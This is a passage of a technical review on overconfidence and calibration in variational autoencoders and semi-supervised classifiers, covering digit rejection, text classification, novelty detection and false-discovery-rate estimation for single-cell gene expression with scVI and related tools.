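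Training can make this worse, because the unlabelled images include nines. The decoder has to generate them from one of its nine classes, and the easiest way may be to let the "4" class produce both fours and nines. The model's exact posterior would then be confident that a nine is a "4", and more accurate inference would make nines harder to reject. The experiment therefore tests a useful decision, but it does not isolate the error that the reverse KL introduces. Measuring calibration error on ambiguous images of the labelled digits, where a correct class exists, would test that error more directly.

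### Other semi-supervised VAEs

Other work on semi-supervised VAEs doesn't answer this question because it measures accuracy. Felhi and colleagues compared five objectives for text classifiers: one that ignored the unlabelled texts, the ordinary ELBO, the importance-weighted bound, and two partly importance-weighted versions, including the label-focused objective described earlier. All the importance-weighted versions used five draws.

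With 10% of the labels available on film reviews, accuracy was 73.1% without unlabelled data, 72.5% with the ELBO, 74.1% with the importance-weighted bound and 74.5% with the label-focused objective. The standard deviations over five runs were between 1.2 and 1.9 points. On news articles, the corresponding figures were 85.9%, 85.8%, 85.3% and 86.1%. When at least 10% of the labels were available, the label-focused objective always had the best or joint-best score among the semi-supervised methods, but the gains were small.

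Felhi and colleagues chose the weight α of the classification loss separately for each objective, from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. On the film reviews, the geometric mean of the chosen weights was about 72 for the ELBO and 19 for the importance-weighted bound. They infer that the importance-weighted bound already reduces the generative model's influence on the classifier. This agrees with the theory, because the bound approaches log p(x) regardless of the classifier. A classifier trained this way depends more on its few labelled examples, so the importance-weighted bound could reduce the overconfidence caused by the reverse KL but increase the overconfidence caused by having few labels.

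Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah (2021), in *Challenging the Semi-Supervised VAE Framework for Text Classification*, removed the objective's penalty for diverging from the prior, the hidden variables other than the label, or both. They used four data sets, each with 4,000 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled texts. With both removed, accuracy was 87.9%, 97.6%, 84.8% and 93.8%, compared with 87.9%, 97.8%, 83.3% and 92.9% for the standard model. Across a wider range of label counts, they found only four statistically significant differences, three in favour of a simplified version.

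Dropping the divergence from the prior should make the classifier more confident. That divergence contains the entropy of q(c|x), the only term that directly rewards spreading probability over several classes. Without the entropy, and with no other hidden variables, the objective for an unlabelled text is

    Σ_c q(c|x) log p(x|c)

The simplified ELBO is a weighted average, so it is highest when all the weight is on the best class. If two equally common classes explain a text in the ratio 60 to 40, the full ELBO is highest with weights of 60/40 and the simplified one with weights of 100/0. The simplification therefore favours certainty for unlabelled texts, but accuracy hardly changed.

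Improving the ELBO also does not always improve classification. In *SHOT-VAE*, Feng, Kong and colleagues (2021) trained M2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Accuracy rose quickly until the ELBO reached a certain value, then stopped rising as the ELBO improved further. They infer that later training improves only the approximation of the continuous variables, while the class probabilities stay stuck in a local minimum. The slope of the reverse KL vanishes for a class that the classifier has nearly ruled out, which would produce this pattern, though they did not test that mechanism.

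To fix this, SHOT-VAE builds the classification loss into the bound, with slightly softened labels. It also blends pairs of unlabelled images that have similar style codes, and trains the classifier to output the same blend of the two images' class probabilities. With labels for 10% of CIFAR-10, these changes cut the error rate from 18.1% to 13.5% and then to 8.5%. But SHOT-VAE also multiplied the divergence from the prior by 0.01 throughout. If that factor applied to the class as well, the entropy had almost no influence, and the 60/40 text above would again get class probabilities close to 100/0. We can't tell from the error rates whether this happened.

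The bound and the rejection score are also only loosely related in the results of Lopez and colleagues. The IWAE had the highest bound and the best rejection score, but the χ-VAE had the lowest bound and nearly the same score as the IWAE, and wake-wake had the second-highest bound and the worst score. Neither SHOT-VAE nor the two text-classification papers report calibration error or repeat the test with unlabelled nines.

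### Novelty detection with the CUBO

Rejecting nines resembles novelty detection, which looks for examples unlike the normal training data. Daniel, Kurutach and Tamar (2019), in *Deep Variational Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, used the chi-squared upper bound (CUBO) for this purpose. Their training data included a few labelled anomalies, and they wanted a model that gives normal data high probability and anomalies low probability. Pushing log p(x) down requires an upper bound, so they maximised

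    ELBO(normal data) − γ × CUBO(anomalies)

where γ sets the weight of the anomalies. They then used the ELBO of a new example as its score.

In each image test, one class counted as normal and the other nine as anomalies, but the labelled anomalies came from only one of the nine. Performance was measured as the chance that a random normal image scores higher than a random anomaly, which is 50% for guessing. With no labelled anomalies, an ensemble of five VAEs reached 94.2% on MNIST and 52.7% on CIFAR-10. When labelled anomalies made up 1% of the training data, the CUBO method reached 97.3% on MNIST and 73.7% on CIFAR-10.

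These gains do not show that a chi-squared objective gives better uncertainty, because a second method from the same paper reached 97.0% and 74.5% using only ordinary ELBOs and a separate prior for the anomalies. The labelled anomalies therefore seem to matter more than the divergence.

The CUBO also seems to work here for a different reason than in the χ-VAE. Daniel and colleagues explain that minimising it pushes the codes of anomalies away from the prior, and they found that training worked better when the CUBO updated only the encoder. But with the decoder fixed, the exact CUBO is lowest when the encoder equals the posterior, so minimising it would not push the codes away. Estimates from a few draws, however, can be far too low. Suppose the prior is N(0, 1) and the image gives no information about the code, so log p(x) can be set to 0. For an encoder N(3, 0.1²), the exact CUBO is infinite,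 but ten draws typically give an estimate of about −6. Gradient descent on such estimates would favour narrow encoders far from the prior. This is the sampling error that Pradier and colleagues warned about, and it probably accounts for the separation.

Novelty detection scores an image by its probability under the model, p(x), whereas the MNIST test scored it by how certain its class was. Scoring by p(x) avoids forcing a nine into one of the nine labelled classes. But it would have helped little in Lopez and colleagues' experiment, because their model trained on thousands of unlabelled nines and so learned to give them a high probability.

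### Overconfidence without a VAE

Semi-supervised classifiers that contain no generative model can also be badly overconfident. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

Loh, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the ECE of several such classifiers. One of them, FixMatch, predicts the class of a lightly altered image. If its confidence exceeds a threshold, it uses that prediction as the label (a pseudo-label) for a heavily altered copy of the image. The last column of the table gives the ECE after they replaced the fixed weights in the final layer with a distribution over weights and averaged the predictions.

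| Data | Labelled images | FixMatch accuracy | FixMatch ECE | ECE with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 94.2% | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 95.7% | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 56.4% | 0.366 | 0.331 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 74.2% | 0.183 | 0.171 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 78.1% | 0.147 | 0.139 |

With 400 labels, FixMatch was right 56% of the time. If it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 93%. In the same setting, confidence kept rising during training while accuracy eventually fell, because the classifier was learning from its own confident mistakes. This overconfidence doesn't involve a posterior over hidden variables. Loh and colleagues reduced it with a distribution over weights, which they fitted with an ELBO, and so with the reverse KL. Averaging over an imperfect distribution can still be better than using a single set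 of weights.

The calibration error depends heavily on the network. Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *Do not trust what you trust*, also ran FixMatch on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, but used a pretrained vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. Accuracy was 81% and the ECE was 0.135, little more than a third of the value in the table.

They also found that pseudo-labels contribute to poor calibration. Three methods that train on pseudo-labels were more accurate on CIFAR-100 than a classifier trained on the labelled images alone, but worse calibrated. When the model assigns the same class to the lightly and heavily altered copies of an image, the loss is minus the logarithm of the largest class probability, so it keeps falling until that probability reaches 100%. Such images made up more than 80% of the unlabelled images that the methods selected. Penalising large differences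 between class scores lowered the ECE of all three methods in every setting tested, for example from 0.278 to 0.216 for FixMatch with 200 labels.

This cause does not carry over directly to M2, because the pseudo-label loss pushes entropy down, whereas the M2 bound includes the classifier's entropy as a reward. But both approaches use a small labelled set, a classification loss that neural networks can drive towards zero, and a classifier whose own predictions shape later training. So some of the overconfidence in a semi-supervised VAE probably has nothing to do with the reverse KL. These studies do not show how much, because none of them trains the same classifier with and without the generative model and compares the ECE.

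The closest parallel to the unlabelled nines is *CaliMatch* (Bae, Kim and Do, 2025). In its tests, 30% or 60% of the unlabelled images belonged to classes with no labels. It builds on OpenMatch, which adds a yes-or-no detector for each known class, so an image can be rejected by all of them. CaliMatch calibrates both the classifier and the detectors during training. It softens each training label to match the model's accuracy on validation images at the same level of confidence, and it rescales the scores by a learned factor.

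The table gives results for the 60% setting. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how well each method detected images from the unseen classes.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | ECE of classifier | F1 for unseen classes | ECE of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | OpenMatch | 86.2% | 0.115 | 0.881 | 0.126 |
| CIFAR-10 | CaliMatch | 87.6% | 0.029 | 0.883 | 0.064 |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenMatch | 65.7% | 0.256 | 0.696 | 0.338 |
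| CIFAR-100 | CaliMatch | 68.6% | 0.025 | 0.687 | 0.114 |

Bae and colleagues changed the labels and rescaled the scores, without using an approximate posterior. On CIFAR-100, this cut the classifier's calibration error by a factor of ten and the calibration error of detection by a factor of three, but detection did not improve. A method can therefore become much better calibrated without getting better at spotting unseen classes. Similarly, the gap between 0.35 and 0.45 for the unlabelled nines could exist even if the VAE and the IWAE were equally overconfident.

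## Error rates in gene-expression analysis

Biologists often use differential expression analysis to find genes that are more active in one type of cell than in another. The data come from single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts the RNA copies of each gene in individual cells. The counts are noisy, so any list of differing genes is likely to include some that do not actually differ. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of such errors on the list. A scientist usually sets a target, such as 5%, and reports the longest list whose estimated FDR meets it. If the estimate is wrong, the true FDR may exceed the target.

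### From probabilities to an error rate

A Bayesian method first computes a probability p_g for each gene g, the posterior probability that the gene's expression differs between the two cell types by more than a threshold δ. The usual scale is the log fold change, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two expression levels, so a value of 1 means a doubling. The threshold excludes differences too small to matter. The method then ranks the genes by p_g and computes

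    estimated FDR of the top k genes = average of (1 − p_g) over those k genes

In the following invented example, two methods rank five genes in the same order, but only the first is calibrated.

| Gene | Calibrated p | Estimated FDR of the list so far | Overconfident p | Estimated FDR of the list so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 1.0% | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.97 | 2.0% | 0.99 | 0.6% |
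| C | 0.90 | 4.7% | 0.98 | 1.0% |
| D | 0.80 | 8.5% | 0.95 | 2.0% |
| E | 0.60 | 14.8% | 0.90 | 3.6% |

With a target FDR of 5%, the calibrated method reports three genes. The overconfident one reports all five and estimates an FDR of 3.6%, when the actual figure is 14.8%. A score based on ranking, like the one for rejecting nines, would be the same for both methods. Comparing estimated with actual FDR also avoids the other difficulty with the nines, which belonged to none of the classes the model could choose, because every gene in a simulation either differs or does not. The test is still not a complete check of calibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a list.

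### The scVI experiment

Lopez and colleagues ran this test on scVI (single-cell Variational Inference), a VAE for RNA counts. In scVI, a short vector z represents the biological state of a cell, and the decoder turns z into an expression level for every gene. Each observed count follows a noise distribution whose mean is that level times a factor for how many transcripts the sequencing captured from the cell. The expression levels are a fixed function of z, so all the uncertainty about them comes from uncertainty about z. If the encoder's distribution over z is too narrow, the model can therefore be overconfident about many genes at once.

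The true FDR is unknown on real data, so the researchers simulated counts for 100 genes in two cell types. Each gene's typical expression in the second cell type was the same as in the first, about twice as high, or about half as high. They trained scVI with each of the four objectives and measured the average gap between the estimated and the actual FDR.

| Training objective | Held-out bound (higher is better) | Pareto k | Error in estimated FDR |
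|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | −380.42 | 0.71 | 5.78 |
| IWAE | −372.86 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Wake-wake | −372.78 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| χ-VAE | −371.69 | 0.69 | 0.27 |

The paper gives no unit for the error, but the figures are presumably percentage points, since an FDR cannot exceed 1. If so, the VAE's estimate was off by nearly 6 points on average and the others by about half a point or less. The errors are absolute, so they do not show whether the VAE underestimated the FDR, as overconfidence would cause it to, or overestimated it.

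The VAE also learned the worst model of the data. Its bound is 7.6 to 8.7 nats per cell below the others', so it gives a typical held-out cell a likelihood thousands of times lower.

### Better sampling did not rescue the VAE's model

To separate the effect of the model from that of the approximate posterior, Lopez and colleagues froze each decoder and estimated the FDR with several encoders. They also tried the combined encoders of the three-step procedure and annealed importance sampling (AIS), which uses no encoder. AIS moves draws from the prior to the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions, here with 500 steps and 100 draws. The next table gives the FDR error for each pairing.

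| Model trained as | VAE encoder | IWAE encoder | Wake-wake encoder | χ-VAE encoder | Combined encoders | AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5.64 | 5.16 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 5.63 | 5.78 |
| IWAE | 1.07 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Wake-wake | 1.04 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| χ-VAE | 1.15 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

No sampling method brought the error of the VAE's model below 5. Changing only the decoder had a far larger effect. With an encoder fitted by the reverse KL in every case, the error fell from 5.64 on the VAE's model to between 1.04 and 1.15 on the other three. On those three models the choice of encoder also mattered, and the best alternatives to the reverse-KL encoder cut the error by a further factor of three to five.

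If a model describes the cells badly, more accurate sampling only brings the estimates closer to that model's wrong answer, and a low Pareto k does not rule this out. On the VAE's model, the combined encoders had the lowest k in the experiment, 0.25, but an FDR error of 5.63.

New encoders fitted to the VAE's model matched its posterior easily, with k between 0.25 and 0.40 for every type except the VAE's own. But when the researchers fitted a reverse-KL encoder to the other three models, k rose to between 1.21 and 1.28. A reverse-KL encoder could not cover the posteriors of these better models, so the VAE's decoder probably shifted towards a posterior that was easier to match, as it did in the linear model.

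Another possible explanation is that the VAE makes little use of z, which would keep its posterior close to the prior and therefore easy to approximate. In the linear model, two techniques for countering this problem roughly halved the VAE's error. Lopez and colleagues did not try them on scVI, so some of the VAE's large error may come from poor training that a simple schedule change would fix.

The three-step procedure selects the χ-VAE's model, which has the highest bound, and its combined encoders give the lowest error, 0.23. This is slightly lower than the error from AIS (0.27) and the best single encoder (0.32). On the IWAE and wake-wake models, however, the combination had the lowest k but a higher error than the wake-wake and χ-VAE encoders alone. So k was a poor predictor of which encoder would estimate the FDR best, even for a fixed model.

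### Limits of the simulation

Lopez and colleagues had to modify scVI to get usable importance weights. The original model treats each cell's capture factor as a second hidden variable, whose posterior variance could become very large. This made the weights unstable, and k was high for every training objective. Lopez and colleagues replaced this variable with the cell's total transcript count, so the error rates above describe the modified model. They report that the alternative objectives also improved FDR control in the original model.

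The paper describes the experiment inconsistently. The main text mentions 10,000 cells of five types, and the appendix 1,000 cells in two states. The main text reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.85 for ranking genes with the VAE's model, while the appendix reports 0.92 to 0.94. Either way, the ranking was worse than with the other models, which scored above 0.95. For each of the four models, the main text also gives the same value, to two decimals, for the importance-weighted bound and a separate AIS estimate of log p(x). Two different estimators would rarely agree so exactly, so one row may be a copy of the other. The wake-wake and χ-VAE encoders also have equal FDR errors on three of the four models. These problems weaken comparisons between the three better objectives, whose errors differ by only a few tenths and are reported without any measure of spread, but they do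 not explain the gap of more than 4 points between the VAE's model and the rest.

The simulated problem was also easier than a real one. If the three possible states of a gene were equally likely, two thirds of the genes differed in expression, whereas in practice the share may be a few per cent. The simulation did not include variation between laboratories or patients.

### Successors of the method

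Boyeau, Lopez and colleagues had already tried a different remedy in a short 2019 paper, *Deep Generative Models for Detecting Differential Expression in Single Cells*. They kept the ELBO and replaced scVI's usual mean-field encoder with a normalizing flow.

The test used 8,000 simulated cells of two types and measured how often intervals for the log fold change contained the true value. The calibration error, which is the average squared gap between nominal and actual coverage, was 0.0031 for the usual encoder and 0.0019 for the flow. These correspond to typical gaps of 5.6 and 4.4 percentage points. The test covered only nominal levels from 10% to 40%, so it is weak evidence about the 95% intervals that scientists usually report. The flow's intervals were better calibrated even though they were often shorter than the usual encoder's. If the usual encoder's independence assumption had simply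 made its intervals too narrow, the flow's should have been longer.

They also counted the genes that each method wrongly put on its list:

| Method | Share of listed genes below the threshold |
|---|---|
| DESeq2 | 0.03% |
| scVI with the flow | 0.8% |
| scVI with the usual encoder | 1.3% |
| edgeR | 4.2% |
| MAST | 20.6% |

DESeq2, edgeR and MAST are standard statistical packages that don't use a VAE. The 1.3% is the share of wrong genes on a list, while the large error that Lopez and colleagues found for the VAE is the gap between that share and the method's own estimate of it. The two results are compatible because a method can make few mistakes and still estimate their number badly.

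The full successor is lvm-DE, which Boyeau, Regier and colleagues (2023) published in *An empirical Bayes method for differential expression analysis of single cells*. It takes any fitted generative model of this kind, tests for differences above a threshold, and controls the FDR. In the preprint, Boyeau and colleagues (2022) applied it to scVI and to scSphere, another deep generative model, and reported that both estimated fold changes and detected differentially expressed genes better than the leading alternatives. These results don't show how close the estimated FDR is to the true one.

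The software package scvi-tools now includes this method. According to scvi-tools' *Differential Expression*, the program pools the approximate posteriors of the cells in each group, draws expression levels from each pool, and computes the probability that the log fold change exceeds δ. The user can set δ or let the program estimate it from the data. The program then reports the longest list of genes whose FDR, estimated with the formula above, is below the target.

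According to a reply in a user-forum thread, *Understanding `differential_expression()` and lvm-DE*, lvm-DE runs by default, and a separate setting turns on the importance weights. The user who asked the question found that the weights changed the results considerably. The settings in the guide take effect after training. They can correct the encoder's error, but they don't change the decoder, which caused most of the error in the simulation by Lopez and colleagues.

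### An independent benchmark

Hafner, Sturm and colleagues (2025), in *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings*, compared scVI with seven other methods on simulated cells from several donors. In a check where no genes differed, they ran scVI at 2,000 FDR targets. The share of genes it listed as differing was larger than the target for every target above 0.03, and smaller for targets below 0.03.

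No genes differ in this check, so every listed gene is an error and the FDR of any list is 100%. At a target FDR of 5%, scVI listed more than 50 of every 1,000 genes, giving them an average probability of at least 95% of differing. It was severely overconfident about those genes, though the check is harsher than a normal analysis, in which some genes do differ.

The encoder may not be the only source of error. Cells from one donor resemble each other, so an analysis that treats them as independent understates the uncertainty. Hafner and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 cells per donor and a correlation of only 0.05 between cells of the same donor, the variance of a group average is about 50 times what such an analysis would report. Its intervals would therefore be about seven times too narrow. Under a model that describes cells but not donors, a chance difference between two sets of donors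 can look like a difference between the groups, even if the posterior is exact. However, Hafner and colleagues did give scVI the donor of each cell as an input, and they found its weak results on pooled data surprising.

Its ability to rank genes depended heavily on the design. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over 20 simulations in which 5% of the genes differed.

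| Simulated data | scVI | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| One data set, ten donors | 0.87 | 0.93 (DESeq2) |
| Three batches pooled | 0.66 | 0.78 (permutation test) |
| Pooled batches with very unequal groups | 0.22 | 0.94 (permutation test) |

The last row is an extreme case, with nine donors from one condition and one from the other in each batch. On real lung-cancer data, scVI's top 100 genes overlapped more between subsets than those of any other method, but had little overlap with the other methods' lists. Results can therefore be consistent across subsets and still be wrong. The benchmark tested only the existing scVI tool and did not compare training objectives, so it cannot show whether the chi-squared or importance-weighted versions would have done better.

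### Classifiers of cell types

scANVI, which Xu, Lopez and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Probabilistic harmonization and annotation of single-cell transcriptomics data with deep generative models*, is the closest biological counterpart to the digit classifier. It extends scVI to label cell types when only some cells have labels. Its hidden variables have the same structure as those of M1+M2, with the cell type in place of the digit, so it can become overconfident for the same reasons. Xu and colleagues suggest that the posterior over cell types is particularly useful when the existing labels are not fully reliable, but this use depends on calibration. They compared scANVI with other methods on accuracy, scalability and adaptability.

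scvi-tools' *Benchmarking the scANVI fix* reports that, before version 1.1.0, a programming error made the classifier treat its raw scores as probabilities. This slowed training and worsened accuracy, calibration and the transfer of labels to new data. A poor calibration result from an older version may therefore be due to this error rather than the reverse KL.

*ProtoCloud* (2026) reports calibration figures for a different cell-type classifier. The classifier scores each cell by its similarity to the known types and converts the scores to probabilities by isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve relating the scores to the observed frequency of correct labels. The conversion reduced the expected calibration error from 0.198 to 0.031. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell from 0.092 to 0.048. The average probability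 and the accuracy were both 96.0% among cells marked as certain, and 77.9% and 78.3% among ambiguous cells.

The same correction could be applied to a VAE's class probabilities after training with any objective. It requires labelled cells that resemble the new ones, and it barely changes the ranking of the cells, so it would not help a classifier that ranks unfamiliar cells badly.
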